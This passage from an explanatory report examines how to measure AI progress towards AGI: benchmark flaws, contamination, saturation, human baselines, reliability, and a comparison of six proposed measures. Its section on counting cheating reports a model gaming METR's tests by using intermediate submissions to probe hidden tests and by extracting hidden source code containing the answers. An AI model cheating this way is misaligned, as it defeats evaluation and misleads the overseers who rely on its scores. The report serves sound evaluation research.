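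That scheme isn't practical as he describes it. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns in ten colours, which allows 10⁹⁰⁰ full-size grids, too many to label even a tiny fraction of them. But a developer could train a model on a large sample of similar puzzles, so a high score might still partly reflect practice with the format.

Roitblat is right that passing a test does not prove that a system has general ability, but it can still be evidence. Scientists often infer causes from effects by looking for observations that rival explanations would not predict. Suppose a system with general ability would pass a test 90% of the time. If the questions are on the internet, a system that has memorised the answers might also pass 90% of the time, so a pass would not change the odds between the two explanations. If new questions reduce the memoriser's chance to 10%, a pass multiplies the odds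 in favour of general ability by nine. Passing three such tests on unrelated kinds of task would multiply them by 729, provided that no single shortcut works on all three.

Roitblat accepts that carefully designed experiments could test whether a competence is general, and he compares them with research from the 1980s on whether animals had learned specific associations or were using concepts. With an AI system, a tester can reword the questions or measure the component skills separately. Bean and colleagues cite evidence that models tested on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind.

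How a system reaches its answers matters little to a forecast of HLMI, and Roitblat himself accepts benchmarks when the task is the goal, as with reading X-rays. The method becomes important when someone uses a score on one set of tasks to infer how the system would perform on the rest.

### Broken tasks

Novel tasks are little help if the scoring is wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 from real bug reports in open-source projects. A model must write a fix that passes hidden tests. Three software engineers had independently checked each problem. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

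OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that the description did not ask for. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

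The 59.4% is the error rate among problems that models tended to fail, not across the whole benchmark. The errors affect 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. If nobody could solve those without luck or inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best model had already reached 81%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, which is more than the share of sound tasks on either count, so it must have passed some broken ones. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers said the main problem was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.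 Flaws can therefore raise scores as well as lower them, and an audit of only the problems that models fail, like the earlier one, will miss many of the flaws that raise scores.

A benchmark can contain serious errors even when experts write and vet it. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's original problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The changes affected 19 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier, so scores from before and after the correction are not directly comparable.

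### Contamination and the cost of secrecy

SWE-bench Verified's tasks come from public projects, and AI companies train their models on public code, including the original fixes. This was another problem with the benchmark, and better test cases could not have solved it. To look for this contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks, and used another model to check that GPT-5 was not giving the answers away. All three models could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions in detail. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identification number.

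GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI found evidence that exposure to a problem made success more likely, but did not establish how much of a model's score came from exposure. Sarma and colleagues cite similar signs of exposure to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. When researchers hid one of the answer options, GPT-4 guessed it 57% of the time.

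Keeping the tasks private protects them, but it also means that outsiders can't check them for errors and have to trust the people who control access. Epoch, for example, has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems. OpenAI, whose models take the test, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so it can study problems that its competitors can't.

Private tests also lose their value over time. Bean and colleagues point out that developers keep the techniques that do well on a popular benchmark, so their models gradually adapt to it even if nobody leaks an answer. Sarma and colleagues recommend adding new questions every month, generating tasks during testing, strictly controlling access to private tasks, and basing the whole effort outside the leading AI companies. A sensible compromise would be for an independent body to hold the tasks, let outside experts inspect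 them in confidence, and publish each batch after retiring it.

### Saturation

Even a sound, private test stops being useful once models can do nearly all of it. MMLU lasted about three years. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the roughly 90% expected of human experts. Newer tests have lasted less time. On SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, it rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The correction in June may account for part of that rise, but it changed too few problems to explain most of the increase.

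Near the ceiling, a test can hardly distinguish one model from another, and flawed tasks account for a growing share of the failures. Small tests are imprecise well before that point. If FrontierMath's 43 hardest problems are a sample of all the problems of that kind, the standard error of a 50% score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 43) = 0.076

or 7.6 percentage points. A model that scores 60% may then be no better than one that scores 50%. Only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models.

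Chess ratings have no ceiling because they depend on the strength of the opponents, who also improve. METR's time horizon also has no ceiling in principle, since a task can always be longer, but somebody has to build and check longer tasks before models can complete nearly all the existing ones.

### Which people, and under what conditions

Most definitions of AGI compare machines with people, but only 32.4% of the benchmarks in the review included a human baseline. Sarma and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues, add that existing baselines are often not rigorous or transparent enough for a reliable comparison.

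*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, lists what a report should state about a human baseline, including how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI system's. Reports should also state time limits and pay, because someone who earns a bonus for success has more reason to persist than someone on a flat fee. They should also list the tools people could use. FrontierMath lets models run computer code, so a mathematician with only pen and paper would be a poor comparison.

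In METR's baseline, professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, according to Kwa and colleagues, although most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A 50% success rate for an AI system, though it sounds poor, may therefore not be far below what skilled people achieved under the same conditions.

The baseline can also distort a trend. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, using engineers' estimates of how long each fix would take someone with a few hours' familiarity with the code. The time horizon doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the engineers underestimated how long the tasks would take, especially the easiest ones. Weaker models succeed mainly on easy tasks, so the low estimates would have made those models' horizons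 look too short and the later improvement look too fast.

A human baseline also has to use the kind of people the forecast refers to. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI refers to professionals at the 90th percentile, so comparing a system with average contractors can't show whether it meets that definition.

### How to count cheating

METR (2026) got three very different results when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

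| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

The scoring rule changes the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. The two figures are about 4.6 doublings apart, or between 13 and 20 months of progress at the doubling times METR has published for recent models.

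METR normally counts cheating as failure, because code that only fools a checker is worthless to anyone who wants to use it. This may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success may overstate that ability. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

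METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models. This conclusion may well be right, but a forecaster can't use it as fresh evidence for the trend, since METR partly relied on the trend to reach it.

Testers can at least set the scoring rule in advance and also publish the results under alternative rules. They can do the same for prompts, which METR thinks can affect how often a model cheats, and for the harness (the software around the model), which greatly affected GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

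### Average success and reliability

Even with an agreed scoring rule, evaluators still have to decide how often a system must succeed. METR's 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long as its 50% horizons. If METR's fitted curve kept the same shape at higher success rates, a system with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about 2.4 hours at 80%, 24 minutes at 95% and less than four minutes at 99%. The last two figures are only illustrative, because Kwa and colleagues say their data can't support confident estimates at very high success rates. Someone who can easily check the work and try again may care most about the 12-hour figure, but anyone who has to rely on the first attempt needs one of the shorter ones.

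Demonstrating high reliability takes many trials. A tester needs 14 successes in a row to be 95% confident that a system succeeds at least 80% of the time, and about 300 in a row to be equally confident that it succeeds at least 99% of the time.

Averages also hide whether a system succeeds and fails on the same tasks each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes running each task several times and calculating

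C = [(2p₁ − 1)² + (2p₂ − 1)² + … + (2p_T − 1)²] / T

where p₁ is the share of attempts that succeed on the first task and T is the number of tasks. Suppose one system always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, while a second solves every task half the time. Both average 50%, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second has a consistency of 0. A user can learn which tasks to give the first system. With the second, every attempt is a coin toss.

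GPT-5 always solved about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and never solved another third, so its consistency on them is at least 0.67. A measure must report consistency alongside the average score, because a system that always fails also has a consistency of 1.

How far people can rely on a system also depends on whether it still succeeds when somebody rewords the task or a tool breaks, and whether its stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that when AI systems act on their own, most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. A success rate counts both equally, so testers also need to record how serious each failure was and the steps the system took.

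### Predicting performance elsewhere

Forecasters mainly want to know how AI will do on work that a test leaves out. A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast performance elsewhere. Intelligence tests have modest predictive validity for people, since their scores correlate with one another and, more weakly, with later school grades. Roitblat argues that they have none for machines. A large vocabulary is some evidence of intelligence in a child, but a model's designers determine its vocabulary. He also notes that 20 hours of practice raises scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, by 115 points, and language models have trained on far more practice material than anyone could memorise in that time.

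This is a good reason not to assume that a test that predicts human performance will also predict a machine's. Researchers can still check whether it does. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete, so tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. But all of the tasks involved software or research. Kwa and colleagues warn that real work often involves other people, changing circumstances and a need for high reliability, and that tests like theirs may not be enough to forecast how models will perform at it.

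A better check would be to use existing scores to predict how new models will do on a different kind of work, such as negotiating a contract, and to publish the predictions before anyone tests the models on it. The predictions should be more accurate than guesses based only on each model's release date. Newer models are better at most things, so almost any two tests will appear to predict each other across several years of models.

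Testers would have to repeat the check with each generation of models. Sarma and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A score that once predicted performance on real work well may stop doing so after developers train their models to raise it.

### Requirements for any measure

A measure of progress towards AGI should meet these nine requirements:

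1. **Validity.** The designers define the ability they want to measure, say what they have left out, and give evidence that the tasks represent it.
2. **Rival explanations.** The tasks are new and varied enough that memorised answers or a single shortcut would not produce a high score.
3. **Sound tasks.** Independent reviewers check the tasks and answers, including those that models get right, and publish the error rate.
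4. **Unseen tasks.** Models have not trained on the tasks or their solutions, no company under test has special access, and outside experts can inspect the tasks in confidence.
5. **Room at the top.** The best current system scores well below the maximum, and the test has enough tasks to distinguish real improvements from chance.
6. **Fair human comparison.** The testers report who took part, how they recruited and paid them, and what time and tools they allowed. The people match the standard in the forecast.
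7. **Stated scoring.** The testers decide in advance how to treat cheating, repeated attempts, prompts and harnesses, and they show how much the result changes under other reasonable choices.
8. **Reliability.** Results cover repeated attempts at more than one required success rate, and they record how serious the failures were.
9. **Prediction.** Scores have correctly forecast performance on work outside the test, and have done so better than release dates alone.

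## How well do the measures proposed so far do this?

None of the six main proposals meets all nine requirements. Some define general ability carefully but include no tasks to test it, while others include many tasks but no clear account of what the combined score represents.

### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common scale for AI like the one engineers use for self-driving cars. It grades a system on performance, which is how well the system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, and on generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard.

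| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | a calculator | people doing small online tasks for pay |
| 1: Emerging | an unskilled person, or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4: Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none |
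| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none |

A general system has to reach the standard on most cognitive tasks and be able to learn new skills and recognise when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT in September 2023 as Competent at short essays and simple code but Emerging at most other work, so they classed it as Emerging AGI.

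The levels can settle some arguments about whether AGI exists. Agüera y Arcas's claim that it arrived years ago fits the Emerging AGI level, while Morris and colleagues match the definition in OpenAI's Charter to Virtuoso AGI. People who hold these two views could agree completely about what a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

Autonomy has its own scale, which runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to fully independent agent. Morris and colleagues keep it separate from capability because people decide how much control to hand over. A learner driver may switch off a working self-driving system without making it any less capable. OpenAI's Charter combines capability and autonomy by requiring AGI to be "highly autonomous".

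Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark. They left open which tasks count, whether any are compulsory and what share a system must master, though they expected that share to be very high but below 100%. A system that matches the median skilled adult on 85% of tasks would be Competent AGI if the threshold were 80%, but only Emerging AGI if it were 90%.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), use several grades of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues treat a system as either narrow or general. The objection is fair, since a system with expert skill at half of all cognitive work has no obvious place in their table. But finer grades would also need an agreed list of tasks, which is still missing.

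Morris and colleagues give a workable rule for disproving a claim: critics only need to find several tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Establishing the claim is harder, because the system must pass most of a broad set of tests, including new ones that testers keep adding.

### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) goes further and expresses the distance to AGI as a number. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern machine learning, and Gary Marcus, one of the field's best-known critics.

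Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of test results. People who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on others, and the same is true of memory tests or puzzles. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, finds these clusters. The theory arranges them in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. One version has 16 broad abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones and formed ten domains from the rest.

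Each domain is worth 10 points out of 100:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | understand a connected text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve problems in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | work out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
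| Working memory | answer questions about a long video | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | remember a user's correction in later sessions | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil, and recall facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | tell whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | copy a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
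| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The domain scores are far more informative than the total. Ten of the 30 points gained between the two models came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked in this assessment. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, so there is no trend in that domain to extend, even though a straight line through the two totals, plotted against the models' release dates, would reach 100% in early 2029.

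#### Is a workaround an ability?

Developers partly compensate for AI systems' poor memory by letting a model take in a very long text at once, such as all the code in a project, or by connecting it to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. The model has to process a long text afresh each time, which takes a lot of computation, and they think this method fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated experience.

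This conflicts with one of Morris and colleagues' principles, that a definition of AGI should depend on what a system can do and not on how it does it. Their principle is the better one for forecasting HLMI, which concerns only the work done. If a system with a search tool and a file of notes can do an accountant's job for a year, it doesn't matter that it failed a memory test. Hendrycks and colleagues may still be right that such a system would fail at the job, but testers would have to give it work that lasts for weeks to find out.

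#### Weights and grading

Even with equal weights, the score depends on how the abilities are divided. The list of 16 treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues split them. If they had kept the two together and given the resulting nine domains equal weight, GPT-5 would have scored 61% instead of 57%. Splitting them is defensible, since later versions of the theory do so too, but a four-point difference from that choice alone is a reason not to read much into small changes in the score.

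In *From Checklists to Clusters*, a preprint he drafted with extensive help from chatbots, Reynolds (2025) objects to the weights on more basic grounds. A system that scored 90% for speed and nothing for memory storage would earn nine points towards AGI from those two domains, although it could retain nothing new between sessions. Reynolds calls this kind of scoring a "flat checklist".

The tests were also developed for people, so they may not be valid for AI systems. Factor analysis groups abilities by how they vary among people, and nothing guarantees that they vary in the same way among AI systems. Morris and colleagues had already warned that psychologists' tests might not measure the same thing in a computer. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which rates definitions of AGI against a set of criteria, gives this definition partial credit for stability. The definition's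 proponents can't simply rewrite an established psychological theory when a new system comes out, but they can still choose how to adapt the tests, what memory aids to allow and how to combine the scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but they do not provide a fixed dataset. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but graders may reach different totals. A rise from 57% to 65% could therefore come from a more lenient grader, unless the same people graded both systems by the same rules.

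Full marks require mastery of all ten domains, which many people with degrees probably don't have. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation, so it cannot meet the ninth requirement without further research.

### Averages, weak links and profiles

Suppose a system scores 90% in nine domains and zero in the tenth. The arithmetic mean, which Hendrycks and colleagues use, is

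(9 × 90 + 0) / 10 = 81%

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

(90⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0%

The two calculations describe the same system but make different assumptions about generality. With an arithmetic mean, generality is the total amount of ability a system has, so ten extra points in mathematics make up for ten fewer in memory. A geometric mean multiplies the domain scores together, so a system with no ability in one domain has no generality.

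Stricter rules are also possible. The harmonic mean, which is the number of domains divided by the sum of 1/score, penalises a weak domain more heavily. Using the lowest score as the overall score treats general intelligence as limited by its weakest domain. The table keeps nine domains at 90% and varies the tenth.

| Tenth domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
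|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 81% | 57% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 82% | 72% | 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The geometric mean jumps from zero to 57% when the tenth score rises from 0% to 1%. This is a serious weakness because a test's zero is often arbitrary. A memory test may be too hard to detect a small ability, and adding a few easier questions could raise the score from 0% to 5% without any change in the system.

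Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing a single rule. He uses a family of means,

Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

where the s values are the domain scores. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and −1 gives the harmonic mean, and the formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches zero. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, using an earlier version of the domain scores that put GPT-5's arithmetic mean at 58%.

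GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage should make its geometric mean zero, but Fourati reports 16% because he replaces every zero with one millionth of full marks to keep the mean above zero. With the published domain scores, that floor gives about 15%, while a floor of 1% would give 39%. The difference comes entirely from the choice of floor, so neither figure is very informative about GPT-5.

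Fourati also points out that GPT-5's scores on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, about 10% and 18% for two versions of the model, are much closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because the percentages measure different things and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed how closely they matched.

His underlying complaint about averages still holds, and Hendrycks and colleagues concede it. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside the total. The choice of mean should then depend on what is being forecast. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so the weakest domain matters most. "Most economically valuable work" allows some gaps, so something closer to an average may be enough.

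### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) drop the single score in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Their team at Google DeepMind included Morris and Shane Legg, who had both worked on the levels. The team criticises earlier proposals, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering only part of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people.

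Burnell and colleagues' framework has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones. They exclude speed from the faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want testers to measure it as well.

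An evaluation would take three steps:

1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks are private, vary in format and difficulty, and an independent third party checks both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample is demographically representative of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, testers work out what percentage of those adults the system outperformed. The ten percentages make up its profile, with a margin of uncertainty for each.

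As proposed, this comes closest to meeting the requirements. It covers validity, unseen tasks, independent checking and comparison with humans. The repeated runs needed to estimate uncertainty would also provide some evidence about reliability.

But Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for three hypothetical systems, and they say that existing benchmarks are not good enough to produce real ones. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), a post that accompanied the paper in March, announced a $200,000 competition to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The organisers planned to announce the winners on 1 June. Entrants could try their tests on leading models, so scores on individual tests probably exist. The full profile that the paper proposes would also need tests for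 the other five faculties and results from a large human sample.

#### What a percentile would mean

Most people would not score above the human median in all ten faculties. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. Human abilities tend to go together, but even if scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, the share is only 1 / (10 + 1), or one person in eleven. A system could therefore miss this standard and still be as versatile as a typical adult.

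The standard is also too low for forecasts about professional work, because a representative sample of adults contains few surgeons or patent lawyers. Outperforming 99% of that sample at reasoning would not show that a system could do either job. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to real work, and recommend testing systems directly on the tasks people intend to give them.

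Tools also make it harder to tell what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest. But if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. They liken a model that scores higher with a better harness to a person who seems more intelligent with a calculator. At minimum, they require that people get the same tools, which makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

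### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, started from a different idea in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Deep Blue, for example, could beat the world chess champion but could not have learned draughts. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and his definition has four main terms:

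- The scope is the range of tasks under consideration.
- Priors are what the system knows before it starts learning a task.
- Experience is the information it receives while learning.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the task departs from what the system has already met, so that practised answers aren't enough.

Leaving out details such as how much each task matters, the relation is

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

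for systems that reach the same level of skill. If two players become equally good at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten games and the other after ten million, the first is the more intelligent by this definition, provided that they began with the same knowledge. Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because Chollet defined its terms by the length of the shortest possible computer program for a task, and no general method can find that length.

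#### From coloured grids to games

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles as a practical substitute. The puzzles rely only on knowledge people acquire early in life, such as that objects persist and can be counted, and each gives only a few examples of its rule. Solving them therefore takes few priors and little experience, at least for a person.

ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, kept the grids but made the puzzles harder for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a study in which people with no prior training could solve every task. It also reports that the best entry in that year's competition, out of 1,455 teams, solved 24% of the private tasks at a cost of $0.20 each. Reporting the cost follows from Chollet's concern with efficiency, since a system that tries millions of possible rules may reach the same score as one that quickly finds the right one.

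ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games. ARC Prize (2026) explains that players have to work out the goal and plan over many steps, and that a hidden set of games protects against memorisation. When the test came out in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard harness.

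Astra scored 99.9% on the same day using a harness with features that OpenAI had designed to manage what stays in the model's context. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models because those scores all come from the standard harness. The higher score is better evidence of what someone can do with Astra and suitable software. In Chollet's terms, people could use a harness to add priors. Hints about the games would clearly be priors, but a general method for keeping track of earlier steps would help with many kinds of work and seems a more legitimate part of the system.

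The rapid rise is only weak evidence of efficient learning as Chollet defined it. Keeping a game hidden limits what a model has seen of that game, but the score doesn't account for the enormous amount of text, code and other games in the model's training. A person who solves the same game has had far less experience, so equal scores would not mean equal intelligence by Chollet's formula.

The proposals also disagree about how much such a result matters. Chollet's definition consists entirely of efficient learning, but Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC puzzles within on-the-spot reasoning, which is one of their ten domains. GPT-5 already had seven of the ten points in that domain, so full marks there would have raised its total only from 57% to 60%.

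### Rating tasks by what they demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and their co-authors, shifted attention from the systems to the questions they are asked. A typical benchmark score is the percentage of questions a model answered correctly, say 70%. That score depends on how hard the questions were and what they required, so it reveals little about how the model would do on anything else.

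In this method, a language model rates each question on 18 scales. Some scales cover abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds. Others cover several kinds of knowledge, or features of the question such as how unusual it is. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 (very high demand), with a written description of every level. A question about an obscure chemical reaction might get 5 for scientific knowledge and 1 for reasoning, while a logic puzzle about coloured hats might get the reverse.

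Researchers can then plot how often a model succeeds as the demand on one scale rises. The model's ability on that scale is the demand level at which its chance of success falls to 50%, on questions whose difficulty comes mainly from that scale. METR's time horizon is similar, but uses the length of a task instead of the 18 scales. Two tasks that each take a person an hour may need quite different abilities, and the demand ratings would show the difference.

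Zhou and colleagues rated about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks and tested 15 language models. The ratings showed that some benchmarks didn't measure what their designers intended. One meant to test logical reasoning also required much specialist knowledge, so a low score could have come from weak reasoning or missing knowledge.

The method's best feature is that it predicts success on individual questions. Someone rates a new question's demands, compares them with a model's abilities and estimates the model's chance of success before running it. The predictions were right about 88% of the time for well-known models such as GPT-4o. Always predicting success for a model that answers 80% of questions correctly would be right 80% of the time, so the figure needs a comparison. Zhou and colleagues also found that their method did better than predictors that didn't use the demand ratings, especially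 on unfamiliar kinds of question.

This comes closer to meeting the ninth requirement than any other proposal, but it still covers only test questions. Predicting whether a model can answer a question about contract law is much easier than predicting whether it can negotiate a contract over several weeks. The questions also came from existing benchmarks, so some may have been in the models' training data. A language model rates the questions, and any systematic mistakes it makes would affect every result.

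### One ability number across many tests

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines existing benchmark results into one number per model. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. If α were 0.1, a model ten points above a benchmark's difficulty would score 73%, and one 20 points above it would score 88%.

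Models can be compared without all taking the same tests. Suppose one model took only an old, easy benchmark and another took only a new, hard one. If a third model took both, its results show how much harder the new benchmark is, which puts the first two models on the same scale. Chess ratings similarly compare players who have never played each other.

The index can therefore keep measuring progress after individual tests become too easy. This is useful because, as Sarma and colleagues note, leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. Epoch scores GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167. Hendrycks and colleagues, using an arithmetic mean, put GPT-5 57% of the way to AGI, but Epoch's index has no such endpoint. Its scale is arbitrary, since adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged.

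Russell and Norvig knew Kasparov's chess rating, but the index has no comparable human rating that a model must beat. Epoch could try to add one by entering people's scores on the same tests, but it would first have to decide which people to include, because a mathematician who does well on FrontierMath may be unable to fix a bug in a large program.

Scoring models with a single number also treats them as differing mainly in one general ability. This is a reasonable approximation if models that do well on some tests usually do well on the others, but it hides the exceptions. The index can't detect a weakness that none of its benchmarks test. If few of them require long-term memory, a model without it can keep improving its score. Adding a memory benchmark would help, but one bad result among dozens would lower the model's score only slightly.

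### The proposals against the requirements

Sarma and colleagues recommend comparing several imperfect signals rather than searching for one definitive measure. The six proposals suit this approach because they have different gaps. For example, DeepMind's protocol could supply the human comparison that Epoch's index lacks, and demand ratings could show whether the protocol's tasks isolate the intended faculties.

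The ratings below are judgements about each proposal as published. "Planned" means the proposal includes the requirement but nobody has yet published results that meet it.

| Requirement | Levels of AGI | Hendrycks and colleagues | DeepMind profiles | Chollet and ARC-AGI | Demand scales | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Validity | partly: clear terms, no tasks | partly: human theory, untested for machines | planned | partly: one ability, training left out | partly: explicit scales | no: no defined ability |
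| 2. Rival explanations | planned | partly: reworded questions | planned | partly: new games, one format | partly: separates demands | partly: many tests |
| 3. Sound tasks | no tasks yet | no: left to graders | planned | partly: people solved the tasks | partly: exposes mislabelled tests | depends on each test |
| 4. Unseen tasks | planned | no: left to graders | planned | yes, for the hidden games | no: existing benchmarks | depends on each test |
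| 5. Room at the top | yes in principle | yes for GPT-5 | limited by the human sample | little: Astra at 62.7% or 99.9% | partly: needs harder questions | yes, while Epoch adds harder tests |
| 6. Fair human comparison | partly: percentiles, no sample | no | planned | partly: untrained people | no | no |
| 7. Stated scoring | no: pass mark left open | partly: fixed weights, free grading | partly: method left open | yes: results for both harnesses | yes | partly: tests use different harnesses |
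| 8. Reliability | no | no | partly planned | no | partly: success rates by difficulty | no |
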